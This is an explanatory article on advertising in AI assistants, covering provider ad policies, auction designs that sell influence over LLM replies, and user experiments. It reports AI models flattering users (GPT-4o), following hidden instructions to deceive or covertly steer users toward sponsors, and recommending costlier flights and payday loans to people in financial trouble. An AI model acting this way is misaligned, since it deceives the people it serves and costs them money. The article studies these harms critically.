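Meta has since added Muse, a personal agent. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, CNA reported. The 2025 announcement predates Muse and was written for chats, but an agent that handles a person's errands could learn what they buy and from whom. Meta also offers businesses a Business Agent for dealing with their customers. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, a briefing from the IPA, a British advertising trade body, describes this agent as running personalised customer experiences. Meta could end up supplying both the buyer's agent and the seller's.

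Google's approach to ads differs between its AI products. In May 2025 it announced that labelled ads could appear below and within replies in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app. However, the policy change that Sood reported in October lets Google use connected email and documents for advertising in some services. A company can therefore profit from the data users connect to its assistant even if the assistant has no ads.

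Amazon runs both the shop and its assistant, Alexa for Shopping. It earns fees from outside sellers, sells its own brands and charges for prominent positions, so it has several commercial interests in what the assistant recommends. In 2024, Amazon told advertisers that their products might appear as paid placements in Rufus, an earlier shopping assistant, and that Rufus might write promotional text for them to suit the conversation.

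xAI has gone furthest in its stated plans. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, xAI's assistant, and argued that the ideal moment to advertise a solution is when a user is asking Grok about a problem. OpenAI sells the same moment, but promises to keep the paid solution out of the answer.

Anthropic refuses both. In *Claude is a space to think*, it promises that users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's replies, and that replies will not include product placements users did not ask for. Anthropic says it may change this policy, but promises to explain its reasons if it does.

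| Product | Who can pay for influence | Can payment change the answer? | User model used for ads | What the user can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Advertisers, for labelled ads and Sponsored Agents | No, OpenAI promises | Current chat; with personalisation, also past chats and memories. Advertisers can add customer lists | Personalisation; all ads, by paying for Plus or accepting tighter limits |
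| Meta AI (2025 policy) | Advertisers on Meta's other services | The policy concerns feeds, not answers | Conversations with the assistant, except on listed sensitive subjects | Some ad topics, but not the use of conversations |
| Google AI Mode and Gemini | Advertisers in AI Mode; none in Gemini under the January 2026 position | Labelled ads can sit within AI Mode replies | Search activity; some connected content since October 2026 | Personalised ads; connected accounts |
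| Amazon's shopping assistants | Brands and sellers | Yes, under the 2024 terms for Rufus: paid products with text by the assistant | Shopping history | Interest-based ads, but not sponsored products |
| Grok (2025 plan) | Advertisers | Yes, in its suggestions | Musk did not specify | Musk did not specify |
| Claude | Nobody | No, Anthropic promises | None | No ads to switch off |

A "no" in the third column covers only payments to the provider, but companies can also pay to change what an assistant reads. IPA reports that *TIME* magazine has created versions of its articles for AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI systems, and that brands can pay to include sponsored information in them. When an assistant condenses such an article into a recommendation, the "sponsored" label may disappear. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has reportedly blocked the sponsored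 material. A provider that does nothing about such material could keep its promise never to sell answers and still give users answers that brands have paid to influence.

### What the provider controls without advertisers

The provider would keep most of its influence even if there were no advertisers. Defaults are the simplest example. People on ChatGPT's Free plan can turn ads off without paying, but they get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. To turn ads off, they have to open the settings, select the ad controls, choose to change plan, accept lower message limits and confirm. When they later reach one of those limits, a banner may offer to bring the ads back with a single button. Users have a real choice, but OpenAI has made turning ads back on much easier than turning them off.

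A provider can also favour its own products. OpenAI has a conflict of interest when a user asks ChatGPT whether a Plus subscription is worth the money, or whether a rival assistant would suit them better. Its rule on the independence of answers protects the user from advertisers, but OpenAI isn't an advertiser in that conversation. Anthropic has the same conflict when someone asks Claude about subscriptions. Amazon's conflict is wider because it sells many kinds of goods.

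Engagement targets can also work against the user, as Anthropic argues about ads placed beside a conversation. In its advertising principles, OpenAI promises not to optimise for time spent, although each further reply gives it another place to show an ad. Subscriptions give companies a weaker incentive to increase use, since people tend to renew what they use often.

A training target can go wrong even without advertising. In April 2025, before ChatGPT had ads, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Nobody had paid for the flattery or intended it. OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight in training to signals such as users' thumbs-up ratings, which rewarded the model for what people liked in the moment.

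The remaining source of influence is the model's own slant. Training leaves an LLM more likely to recommend some brands, sources and opinions than others, and the provider can add further slants through hidden instructions. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the change was so clumsy, but they would probably miss a slight preference for one airline. OpenAI promises to optimise answers for what is "most helpful to you", but it also decides what counts as helpful.

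### Promises and technical barriers

Most of the protections described so far are published promises, which a company can break or revise. A technical barrier prevents the prohibited act, at least until someone rebuilds the system. OpenAI claims to have one important barrier, which is that ads run on systems separate from the chat model. If so, an advertiser's bid cannot affect the wording of a reply.

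That separation would not prevent slower kinds of influence. OpenAI could train ChatGPT to ask more follow-up questions, or to steer a conversation about tiredness towards mattresses, without putting any ads in the model's input. The only safeguards against this are the promises about time spent and helpful answers. Users cannot inspect the separation either, so they have to take it on trust unless outsiders find ways to test it.

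The software will not run a campaign aimed at a list of fewer than 25,000 users, but OpenAI can change that minimum. The wording of several of its other commitments also leaves room for change. Personalised ads are "not initially available" in Europe, political ads are "currently" not allowed, and advertisers receive only aggregate reports "for this early test". Such wording is reasonable in a new business, and OpenAI deserves some credit for not claiming more certainty. But someone who confides in ChatGPT this year cannot know which rules will govern the use of that chat in three years.

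Companies can also undermine a sincere promise by accident or neglect. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports on tests by IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, in which six of nine chatbots sent outside tracking services the titles of chats or links to them. A title can reveal an illness or a planned divorce. Refusing cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active. Shared Grok pages also sent a screenshot to TikTok. A provider could truthfully say that it never sells conversations to advertisers while code on its website gave part of them away.

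## How would advertisers bid for influence over an assistant's words?

OpenAI promises that no advertiser's bid can change what ChatGPT writes. But since 2023, economists and computer scientists, including teams at Google and Alibaba, have designed auctions that would sell influence over an assistant's replies. Each design uses a formula to set how much advertisers' money can change a reply and whether the user's interests count at all. All are still research proposals.

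### The ordinary ad auction

Suppose three tyre makers bid $5, $4 and $2 per click for a single advertising slot. In a second-price auction, the $5 bidder wins and pays $4. Each advertiser does best by bidding what a click is worth to it, because its own bid decides only whether it wins, while the highest rival bid sets the price. An advertiser who values a click at $5 but bids $3 loses a slot that would have cost $4. If it bids $7 and a rival bids $6, it wins but pays $1 more than the click is worth to it.

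Search engines sell several ad positions at once. Ausubel (2025) explains in *Auction Design for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Sponsored Search* that each winner in a generalised second-price auction pays the bid of the advertiser one place below. Platforms usually weight bids by relevance as well. A $4 bid on an ad that 3% of viewers will click is worth 12 cents per view, so it beats a $5 bid on an ad that 2% will click, which is worth 10 cents. The winner pays about $3.33 per click, the lowest bid that would still have won.

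ChatGPT's auction belongs to this family. Advertisers have been able to bid for clicks or views, with a default maximum of $60 per thousand views, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT Ads Manager to all US businesses with CPC bidding*. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom LLM interprets what the user wants over several messages, runs the auction and places the ads.

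*ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI began replacing two of its manual bid limits with average cost targets in November 2026. An advertiser names the average price it wants to pay for a click or a sale, and OpenAI's software adjusts the individual bids. OpenAI therefore both runs the auction and bids in it on advertisers' behalf.

### Why a slot auction does not fit a sentence

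When advertisers bid for an ad slot, one wins and the others get nothing. With an LLM, the same reply affects every advertiser. If it praises one tyre, a rival tyre maker may lose a sale even if it never bid. An LLM also draws each reply at random from a range of possible replies, so an advertiser can only buy a better chance of a favourable reply, whereas it can buy a slot outright. The reply the LLM would have given without advertising also deserves some weight, though nobody pays for it.

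Ausubel proposes putting the bids into the model's instructions. In Ausubel's example, a conservative couple in their fifties ask how to spend 24 hours in Annapolis, Maryland. Software converts the bids into ratings, giving a 10 to the highest bidders and a 7 to places that did not bid. It tells ChatGPT that the ratings come from an independent reviewer, and instructs it to base 40% of the recommendation on them and not to mention them in the reply. The Rodeway Inn, which bid $8, replaced the Historic Inns of Annapolis in the recommendations. A children's restaurant and a nudist club each bid $12 but did not appear.

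The model's judgement thus excluded the absurd matches but allowed an inn that it would not otherwise have chosen. The method also depends on giving the model false information and withholding information from the couple. Ausubel's more formal version limits how far bids may shift the chance of a purchase, to protect the search company's credibility. In one variant, the highest bidder gets the whole permitted increase, at the expense of the lowest bidder.

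### A price for changing the odds

Most of the later designs start from an explicit trade-off. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, choose the probabilities of replies to make the following quantity as large as possible:

expected total advertiser value − τ × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number τ (tau) sets how costly each unit of distance is. The best solution has a simple form:

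new chance of a reply ∝ original chance × exp(total advertiser value ÷ τ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 1.

Suppose a customer asks which tyres to buy, and the assistant has three possible replies. Reply A gives neutral advice, B recommends tyres from Bolt, and C recommends tyres from Crest (both makers are invented). Bolt values reply B at 2, Crest values reply C at 1, and τ is 1.

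| Reply | Original chance | Weight after bidding | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: neutral advice | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| B: recommends Bolt | 0.20 | 0.20 × e² = 1.48 | 0.56 |
| C: recommends Crest | 0.20 | 0.20 × e = 0.54 | 0.21 |

The provider's choice of τ matters as much as the bids. If τ were 2, neutral advice would remain the most likely reply, with a probability of 0.41. If τ were 0.5, that probability would fall to 0.05 and B's would rise to 0.84.

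A more general form of the second-price rule charges each advertiser for the loss that its presence causes everyone else. Economists call this loss an externality, and the classic auction based on it is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Here the trade-off's total score equals τ times the natural logarithm of the summed weights. Without Bolt, the weights sum to 1.34 and the score is 0.295. With Bolt, they sum to 2.62 and the score is 0.964. Subtracting Bolt's own expected value of 1.127 (2 × 0.564) leaves about −0.16 for everyone else. Bolt therefore pays the difference between 0.295 and −0.16, or about 0.46.

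About 0.20 of that payment reflects Crest's loss, because reply C would have had a 0.40 chance without Bolt. The other 0.26 is charged for moving the model further from its original answer. If the original answer was the one that served the customer, this charge roughly prices the harm to the customer, but the provider keeps the money.

### Bidding token by token

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes the earliest of these designs, which works at a finer scale, with a new auction for every token. Each advertiser supplies a single-number bid and an LLM that writes the way the advertiser would like. The auction then averages the LLMs' next-token probabilities, weighted by the bids, which gives a linear mixture rather than the exponential formula.

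To compare the two, treat replies A, B and C as single tokens, and suppose that Bolt's LLM always writes B and Crest's always writes C. If Bolt bids 2 and Crest bids 1, B has a two-thirds chance of being chosen and C has a one-third chance. A has no chance, because neither advertiser's LLM would write it. That would matter a great deal in an assistant's answer, but it matters less in the setting Dütting and colleagues had in mind, a space already set aside for commercial content, such as a joint advertisement for an airline and a resort.

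Each random draw has a critical bid, at which the outcome switches from a token the advertiser wants less to one it wants more. The advertiser pays the critical bid if it bids at least that much, and nothing otherwise. Bolt would pay 0.43 on average over all draws. This is close to 0.46 only by coincidence, since the mixing rule and the payment rule are both different.

Dütting and colleagues assume very little about what advertisers want. An advertiser that wants two tokens to have probabilities of 0.6/0.4 prefers 0.7/0.3 to 0.8/0.2, because both err in the same direction and the first is closer to its target. It may have no clear preference between 0.8/0.2 and 0.5/0.5, because they err in opposite directions. Under this assumption, they prove that reasonable incentives require a higher bid always to move the output closer to the bidder's target. The linear mixture meets that condition,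 so it can support second-price payments.

The proof covers only the bids and assumes the advertisers' LLMs are publicly known. Soumalias and colleagues object that an advertiser who submitted a doctored LLM could easily manipulate the result. They also point out that an airline might pay for every word of a sentence about cheap flights to Hawaii and then lose the auction for the brand name at the end.

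*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with an auction in which advertisers report how much each possible next token would be worth to them, given how the reply might continue. The exponential formula then makes the original model more likely to produce valuable continuations. The paper proves that advertisers do best by reporting honestly at every step, provided that a single advertiser wins in the end. Advertisers could hardly calculate these values in real time, so in the practical version the platform estimates the values for them. The auction has so far been tested only in simulations, in which a model predicted what each ad was worth.

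### Bidding on whole replies

Soumalias and colleagues designed an auction, MOSAIC, in which advertisers value complete replies instead of unfinished sentences. MOSAIC first generates candidate replies. Each advertiser then reports a value for each candidate, either directly or through an LLM from which those values can be inferred. MOSAIC reweights the candidates with the exponential formula, corrects for how they were generated, and draws one at random according to the resulting weights.

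Ordinary VCG payments guarantee honest reporting only if the auction finds the exact best solution, which is impossible here because nobody can search every possible reply. MOSAIC uses a payment rule that makes honest reporting the best policy on average for any set of candidate replies, whatever the other advertisers do. An adjustment ties each advertiser's gain to what it contributes. As the number of candidates grows, the expected payment in the tyre example approaches the externality payment of 0.46.

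MOSAIC differs from a slot auction in two ways. First, even a lone bidder pays, because it competes with the original model. Without Crest, Bolt would still pay about 0.47. Second, an advertiser that stays out can end up worse off than if there were no auction, since its rivals' bids may make an unfavourable reply more likely. Companies might therefore pay partly to defend themselves.

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC with Llama-2-7b on 50 invented queries, each with two invented advertisers and 25 random seeds. When the original model wrote the candidate replies without special instructions, it almost never mentioned a brand, and the advertisers gained nothing. The auction worked only when the model writing the candidates was told to try to mention the advertisers. With those instructions, 20 candidates were nearly enough to match the ideal probabilities.

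### Training the bids into the model

*LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by employees of Alibaba's shopping businesses, trains the model itself to respond to bids, which avoids generating many candidate replies. The model takes as input the user's query and profile, the available ads and each advertiser's bid per click. Training rewards replies with a high total value, calculated by multiplying each ad's bid by its predicted clicks and adding the results. It penalises too many ads, formatting errors and departures from the original model. The trained model then writes the reply, including the ads, in one pass. The ideal version of this training would produce the exponential formula again.

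LLM-Auction uses a first-price rule, charging each advertiser its own bid for every click. If every appearance of reply B led to a click, Bolt would pay 2 × 0.56, or about 1.13, if it bid honestly. That is the full value of the influence to Bolt, so it would do better by bidding less. If both tyre makers sought to maximise profit and knew each other's values, Crest would bid nothing, Bolt would bid about 0.56 and reply B would appear 30% of the time. Bolt's expected payment would fall to 0.17.

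Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not make honest bidding the best strategy for such advertisers. They give a payment rule that would, and that would produce 0.46 in this example, but reject it because it requires too much computation. They prove that honest bidding is best for advertisers that want as much business as possible while earning a fixed return on what they spend. That description fits a company with an average cost target better than it fits the profit-maximiser of traditional auction theory. The proof applies to the ideal model, which a trained model only approximates.

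In a simulation, LLM-Auction earned 171 units of revenue per query, compared with 107 for MOSAIC, while inserting fewer ads. But an LLM simulated the users' clicks, and the bids were random numbers that did not respond to the payment rule. The result suggests that training the model places ads more effectively than choosing among candidate responses, but it doesn't show how much either design would earn from advertisers who bid strategically.

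### Counting the user

So far the auction has not directly counted the customer's interests. If neutral advice is worth 1.5 to the customer and the auction adds this to the advertisers' values, reply A's weight rises from 0.60 to 2.69, and the chances of A, B and C become about 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. Bolt's externality payment falls to 0.31 because it gets much less influence. But Bolt pays about 10% more for each percentage point it adds to B's chance, because the price now includes the customer's loss.

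In *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count the value to users alongside the value to advertisers. They imagine an assistant in a food court that can mention a Thai restaurant as one of two options, or insist that it is the best choice and that the user will regret skipping it. The auction sets how strongly each restaurant may influence replies, and VCG payments charge each restaurant for the loss it causes its rivals and users. Because the search for the best settings is imperfect, honest bidding is only approximately the best strategy. The platform would fix the settings for an hour or a day at a time, based on average users. An LLM estimates the value to users, who do not report it themselves.

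Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, protect the unsponsored answer with a minimum price. Their auction runs for each segment of a reply, such as a sentence or paragraph, and advertisers bid per click. Ads compete with ordinary content, such as a Wikipedia page, which is valued by its relevance. An ad that would add less than this content never enters the auction. The remaining sources compete under an exponential formula that also accounts for their relevance.

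In the tyre example, if clicks are certain and the neutral content is worth 1.5, an ad must be worth at least 1.5 to take part, so Bolt qualifies and Crest does not. Neutral advice then has a probability of 0.65, slightly higher than before any advertising, and Bolt has the remaining 0.35. Han and Dai prove that advertisers do best by bidding honestly under their payment rule. Bolt pays about 0.56 under this rule, compared with 0.31 in the version without a minimum price.

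Whether a provider loses money by counting the user therefore depends on the payment rule. Under plain externality payments, its revenue from the two tyre makers falls from 0.53 to 0.35 when it counts the customer's 1.5. With Han and Dai's minimum price, it earns 0.56, slightly more than the 0.53 it earned when it ignored the customer. But if Bolt's value were 1.4 instead of 2, the minimum price would exclude both advertisers and the provider would earn nothing.

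| Design | What advertisers submit | Bolt's expected payment | Is honest bidding best? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's ad auction | A maximum bid or an average cost target | None for the reply, which is not for sale | Broadly, for one slot with manual bids | In use |
| Token auction | One number, and access to an LLM | 0.43, under a different rule | Only partly proved, since the LLMs must be known | Research |
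| MOSAIC | A value for each candidate reply | 0.46, with enough candidates | Yes, on average | Research |
| LLM-Auction | A value per click | 1.13 if Bolt bids honestly | Not for profit-maximisers | Research, with simulated users |
| Quality-preserving auction | A value per click | 0.56, with a minimum price of 1.5 | Yes | Research |

### The case for selling influence

Advertising can pay for service to people who would not or could not subscribe. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) model a single company that chooses the quality, advertising and price of each of its plans. With subscriptions alone, the company offers nothing useful to the people who value the service least, because a good cheap plan would tempt customers on more expensive plans to downgrade. Advertising makes it profitable to serve some of the people left out.

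In Ji and colleagues' model, plans with some advertising are worse than they would be under subscriptions alone. This gives premium users a weaker alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can leave consumers as a whole better off than either a ban or no limit. Their model assumes a monopolist, and competition might change the result. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, conclude from another model that a company facing rivals should show fewer ads, because users can leave.

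The funding argument supports advertising in general much better than selling the words of an answer. ChatGPT's labelled ads already bring in money without changing the answer. Ausubel replies that people will learn to ignore links and banners around an AI answer, so advertisers will stop paying for them. The growth of ChatGPT's advertising business so far counts against this prediction.

Another argument for these auctions is that bids carry information. A tyre maker may have better information than an LLM about whether its tyre suits long winter drives, and may bid more for customers who need such a tyre. In the example, Bolt's tyre becomes the right one if the customer's value of 1.5 moves from neutral advice to reply B. An auction that counts the customer then gives B a chance of 0.85, up from 0.31. An auction that counts only advertisers gives B a chance of 0.56 in both cases, because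 it responds to Bolt's willingness to pay but not to whether the customer values the tyre. Bids match customers with suitable products when advertisers earn most from the customers they serve best, as may happen with repeat purchases and easy returns, but the auction itself does not ensure this.

Defenders can also claim that auctions are efficient, meaning that influence goes to whoever values it most. Even among advertisers, honest bidding can reduce efficiency. *A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes an auction that guarantees at least half of the greatest possible value from the ads it shows. *Truthful by Omission* (2026) describes another auction for ads inside AI answers and gives an example in which the honest outcome achieves about 58% of the best possible value. If the total value leaves out the user,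 even a perfectly efficient auction maximises value only for the people selling.

### The user does not bid

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one of the more protective auction designs for users. The assistant writes its answer without advertising, and the auction then inserts labelled, pre-written ads between passages. Advertisers bid on broad subjects such as hotels or airlines, so they do not see what users ask. Yet the paper defines social welfare as the combined gains of the advertisers and the platform, which leaves out users. In its survey of 48 people, 4.2% found ads in AI responses acceptable and 64.6% found them unacceptable, but the auction does not take those answers into account.

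Designers often use closeness to the original model as a stand-in for the user's interest. This protects fluency and general relevance, but it measures changes in probability, not their consequences. In the tyre example, the charge for raising B's chance is the same whether Bolt makes a good tyre or one with a dangerous fault. The stand-in also assumes that the original model served the user, but the provider may already have trained it to favour something else.

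Adding the user's value directly is better in principle, but somebody has to put a number on it. Users can't easily value advice they haven't read yet. The provider can estimate the value from ratings or whether people return, but both miss harms users never notice, such as paying too much for a tyre they are happy with. The provider also chooses how much weight the number gets. Although an auction can make advertisers report honestly, none of these designs gives the provider a reason to report the user's interest honestly.

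### When a bid measures how easily someone gives in

Advertisers care about sales, which depend on both the product and the person. Suppose Bolt earns $20 from each sale and one customer in ten buys after reading reply B, so the reply is worth $2 to Bolt. Another customer has the same needs and budget but is easier to persuade, so the chance of a sale is 15% and the reply is worth $3. Under the exponential formula, with the original values for Crest and τ, the chance that the assistant gives reply B rises from 0.56 to 0.78, and Bolt's payment rises from 0.46 to 0.99. The more suggestible customer therefore gets a more one-sided assistant, and the provider earns twice as much from the conversation.

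In LLM-Auction, advertisers bid the same amount for every user, and the system multiplies the bid by predicted clicks. A system that learns from clicks and user profiles may learn which users give in easily, without anyone intending it or labelling them as such. It may also learn which users really need tyres, but a click looks the same in both cases.

Personal data had only a small effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, but this offers limited reassurance about ad auctions. An auction can profit from the user model without tailoring any argument, just by identifying the people on whom an ordinary argument already works.

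Dai and Koh (2024), in *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, examine what happens to prices if persuasion becomes precise. They imagine a monopolist whose customers' valuations of a product are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without advertising, the monopolist's best price is 0.50, and buyers together gain 0.125. Advertising in the model raises what people will pay without giving them information, at a cost that grows with the square of the increase. If the seller must raise everyone's valuation by the same amount, the price rises to about 0.57.

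Buyers do much worse if the seller can raise each consumer's valuation by an exact amount. The seller then sets a price of about 0.82 and raises the valuations of some people below it to exactly that level, spending nothing on those who would buy anyway or would cost too much to persuade. At the costs those prices imply, some people who originally valued the product at 0.18 end up paying 0.82. Measured by their original valuations, buyers as a group lose about 0.19. Enthusiastic customers pay more because the seller no longer needs a low price to attract the others.

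The same power can push the price down. Someone directing the advertising on consumers' behalf would raise the valuations of less interested people just enough for the seller to prefer a low price, about 0.27. Consumers would gain overall, although the people persuaded to buy would each pay more than they first thought the product was worth. Whether that makes them worse off depends on whether the advertising distorted their judgement or gave them something they came to value. Dai and Koh analyse both cases.

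No existing system can set a person's valuation to an exact figure, and competition would limit the price increase in most markets, so the model is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size. Dai and Koh find that a ban on targeting or a tax on advertising can reduce the harm, but cannot leave consumers better off than they would be with no advertising. Carefully chosen limits on whom a seller may target and how far it may shift their valuations could leave consumers better off than that, but a regulator would need to know a great deal about what people wanted before they saw the advertising.

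## What happens to users when an assistant favours a sponsor?

An advertiser has reason to pay to influence a reply only if the reply changes what people choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether it does with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive after the study. A fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored. Software picked these at random, so on average they suited the person as well as the others did.

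### Five ways to promote a book

Some participants used an ordinary search page with unlabelled sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to an assistant. One version of the assistant listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally, while the others had instructions to persuade the participant to choose the sponsored one.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
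|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People using the search page did not choose sponsored books detectably more often than the roughly 20% expected by chance. Replacing the page with an assistant that only listed the sponsored books first made no detectable difference either. Instructing the assistant to persuade people raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points. The share choosing an unsponsored book fell from 73.2% to 38.8%, so sellers who had not paid lost almost half of their business.

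Each assistant ran on one of five models, three American (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two Chinese (DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b). The researchers found no reliable differences between the models. Any provider using a model of that generation could probably have produced a similar effect by adding a few lines to the model's instructions.

The models praised the sponsored books lavishly and wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They also linked sponsored books more often to tastes the participant had mentioned. They rarely invented facts. Praise for the sponsored book seems to have mattered less than how the assistant described the alternatives. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant had attached caveats and warnings to the alternatives, or had described them so flatly that participants had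 no reason to want them. The models chose their own tactics as each conversation developed, so these associations do not prove that the tactics caused the choices. If they did, users would have trouble protecting themselves, because an assistant can make a good book sound dull without saying anything false.

### What people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing.

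Most of the low scores came from people who had not noticed any steering. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive assistant reported steering, but 80.1% of the books named by those who did were sponsored. When the assistant had instructions to hide its aim, 14.6% reported steering.

The assistant was less persuasive when it hid its aim. It praised sponsored books less and neglected other books less, and the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by 20.5 points. Velez and colleagues found a similar trade-off in politics, where covert arguments for or against basic income persuaded people far less than an open conversation did. However, the share choosing a sponsored book was still about 14 points higher with the covert shopping assistant than with neutral placement, probably because its users had already raised the subject.

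Users are unlikely to recognise a sponsored assistant by the poorer quality of its answers. In an earlier study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that put personalised ads inside its replies, which lowered its scores on certain standard tests of ability by only about 2%. They also ran an experiment on how people perceived the ads. In comments published by the US Federal Trade Commission, Holtz warned that its sample was fairly small, so it may have missed differences where it found none. Holtz also asked whether sponsored search would have produced the same results. The e-book experiment partly answers that question because it included a search page, and people detected almost nothing there either.

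### Why the labels did so little

The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The published standard errors are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would have left roughly two-thirds of the increase from the instruction to persuade. This comparison is also slightly less reliable than the others, because the labelled and unlabelled versions ran a few weeks apart with separately recruited participants.

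When sponsored books were labelled, the models used nearly the same tactics as before and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw which books were sponsored but didn't connect this to the assistant's advice. The detection score of 35.1% is consistent with that, but it is an imperfect measure. Someone who saw the labels and still thought the assistant was fair would have reported no bias and scored zero.

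This is good evidence that a label does not cancel the effect of a sales argument made by the same assistant that gives the advice. It is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT's labelled ads, which appear outside the answer, because none of the five conditions combined labels with a neutral assistant. But listing sponsored books first had very little effect without an argument to support it, so keeping sponsors out of the answer probably protects people better than labelling a sponsored answer.

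OpenAI's Sponsored Agents are closer to the labelled condition, because they argue for the sponsor. But users reach them by clicking on an ad, whereas the bookshop's assistant offered sponsored and unsponsored books together, as if advising on all of them.

### A book or a dollar

To test whether people wanted the books they had been steered towards, Salvi and colleagues also offered each participant a $1 bonus in place of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the condition. These differences were not reliable, so people who had talked to a persuasive assistant kept their book about as often as people who had used the search page. From this, Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created real conviction.

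Another explanation is that people who accepted the sponsored book had little to regret, because it was picked at random from the five that best matched their request and was usually reasonably suitable. Real sponsors may pay for attention because their products are more expensive or worse than their rivals'. The test also took place before anyone had read the book, when the assistant's praise could still have been making it seem more valuable.

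The stakes were very low, too. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet roughly two-thirds of participants preferred a single dollar, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred two. People who would give up a book for a dollar have no strong reason to resist a recommendation. They might resist harder when choosing a laptop or a mortgage, or they might lean on the assistant more because they understand the product less. (The researchers eventually paid participants the price of the book in cash because they couldn't deliver the books, but they learned of the problem only after the experiment, so it did not affect anyone's choice.)

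The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again between the book and cash. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points with neutral placement, and by 1.2 points with search, though the fall with search could be chance. Only about a third had kept the book at first, so a 5-point fall means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds.

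The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels and the warning. They apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels, although being told about an experiment on manipulation may put people off by itself. Before the explanation, people who had used any of the assistants were no more confident that the book suited them, and no more likely to expect to read it, than people who had searched. They were more satisfied with the experience, however, so a provider that judged its assistant by user satisfaction would not have noticed a problem.

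### When the sponsored option costs twice as much

The bookshop's assistants were told to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models more discretion and a clearer conflict of interest. They had 23 models act as the assistant of a flight-booking site, with instructions suggesting that it prioritise the site's partner airlines. The researchers wrote messages from a customer asking for a recommendation, and the model could offer a cheap flight or a partner's flight at about twice the price.

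Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The companies have since replaced these models, and the newer ones may behave differently.

How often the models promoted the sponsor varied with how wealthy customers seemed from their messages. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers whose job and circumstances suggested they were well off, and to 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. The pattern sometimes ran the other way. When customers had already asked for a particular airline, Llama-4 Maverick with step-by-step reasoning interrupted 53% of the poorer ones to mention a sponsored alternative, but only 31% of the richer ones.

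The travel blog View from the Wing raised one objection in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*: the models were following an instruction, so their behaviour is not evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its users in practice. That is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude about current products. But the instruction was a suggestion that left the models some discretion, and the spread from 28% to 83% shows that they responded to it very differently.

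Wu and colleagues chose the partner airlines at random for each trial, so paying more did not get customers a better airline on average. This weakens another of the blog's objections, that the cheapest flight isn't always best because a wealthy traveller may gladly pay more for a better airline. In a further test, customers had only enough money for the cheap flight, and the models still recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time.

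The most worrying result concerned payday loans, very expensive short-term loans. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". That condition gave every model a reason to leave the lenders out. Claude 4.5 Opus almost always left them out, but the other nine models in this test recommended a lender in at least 60% of trials.

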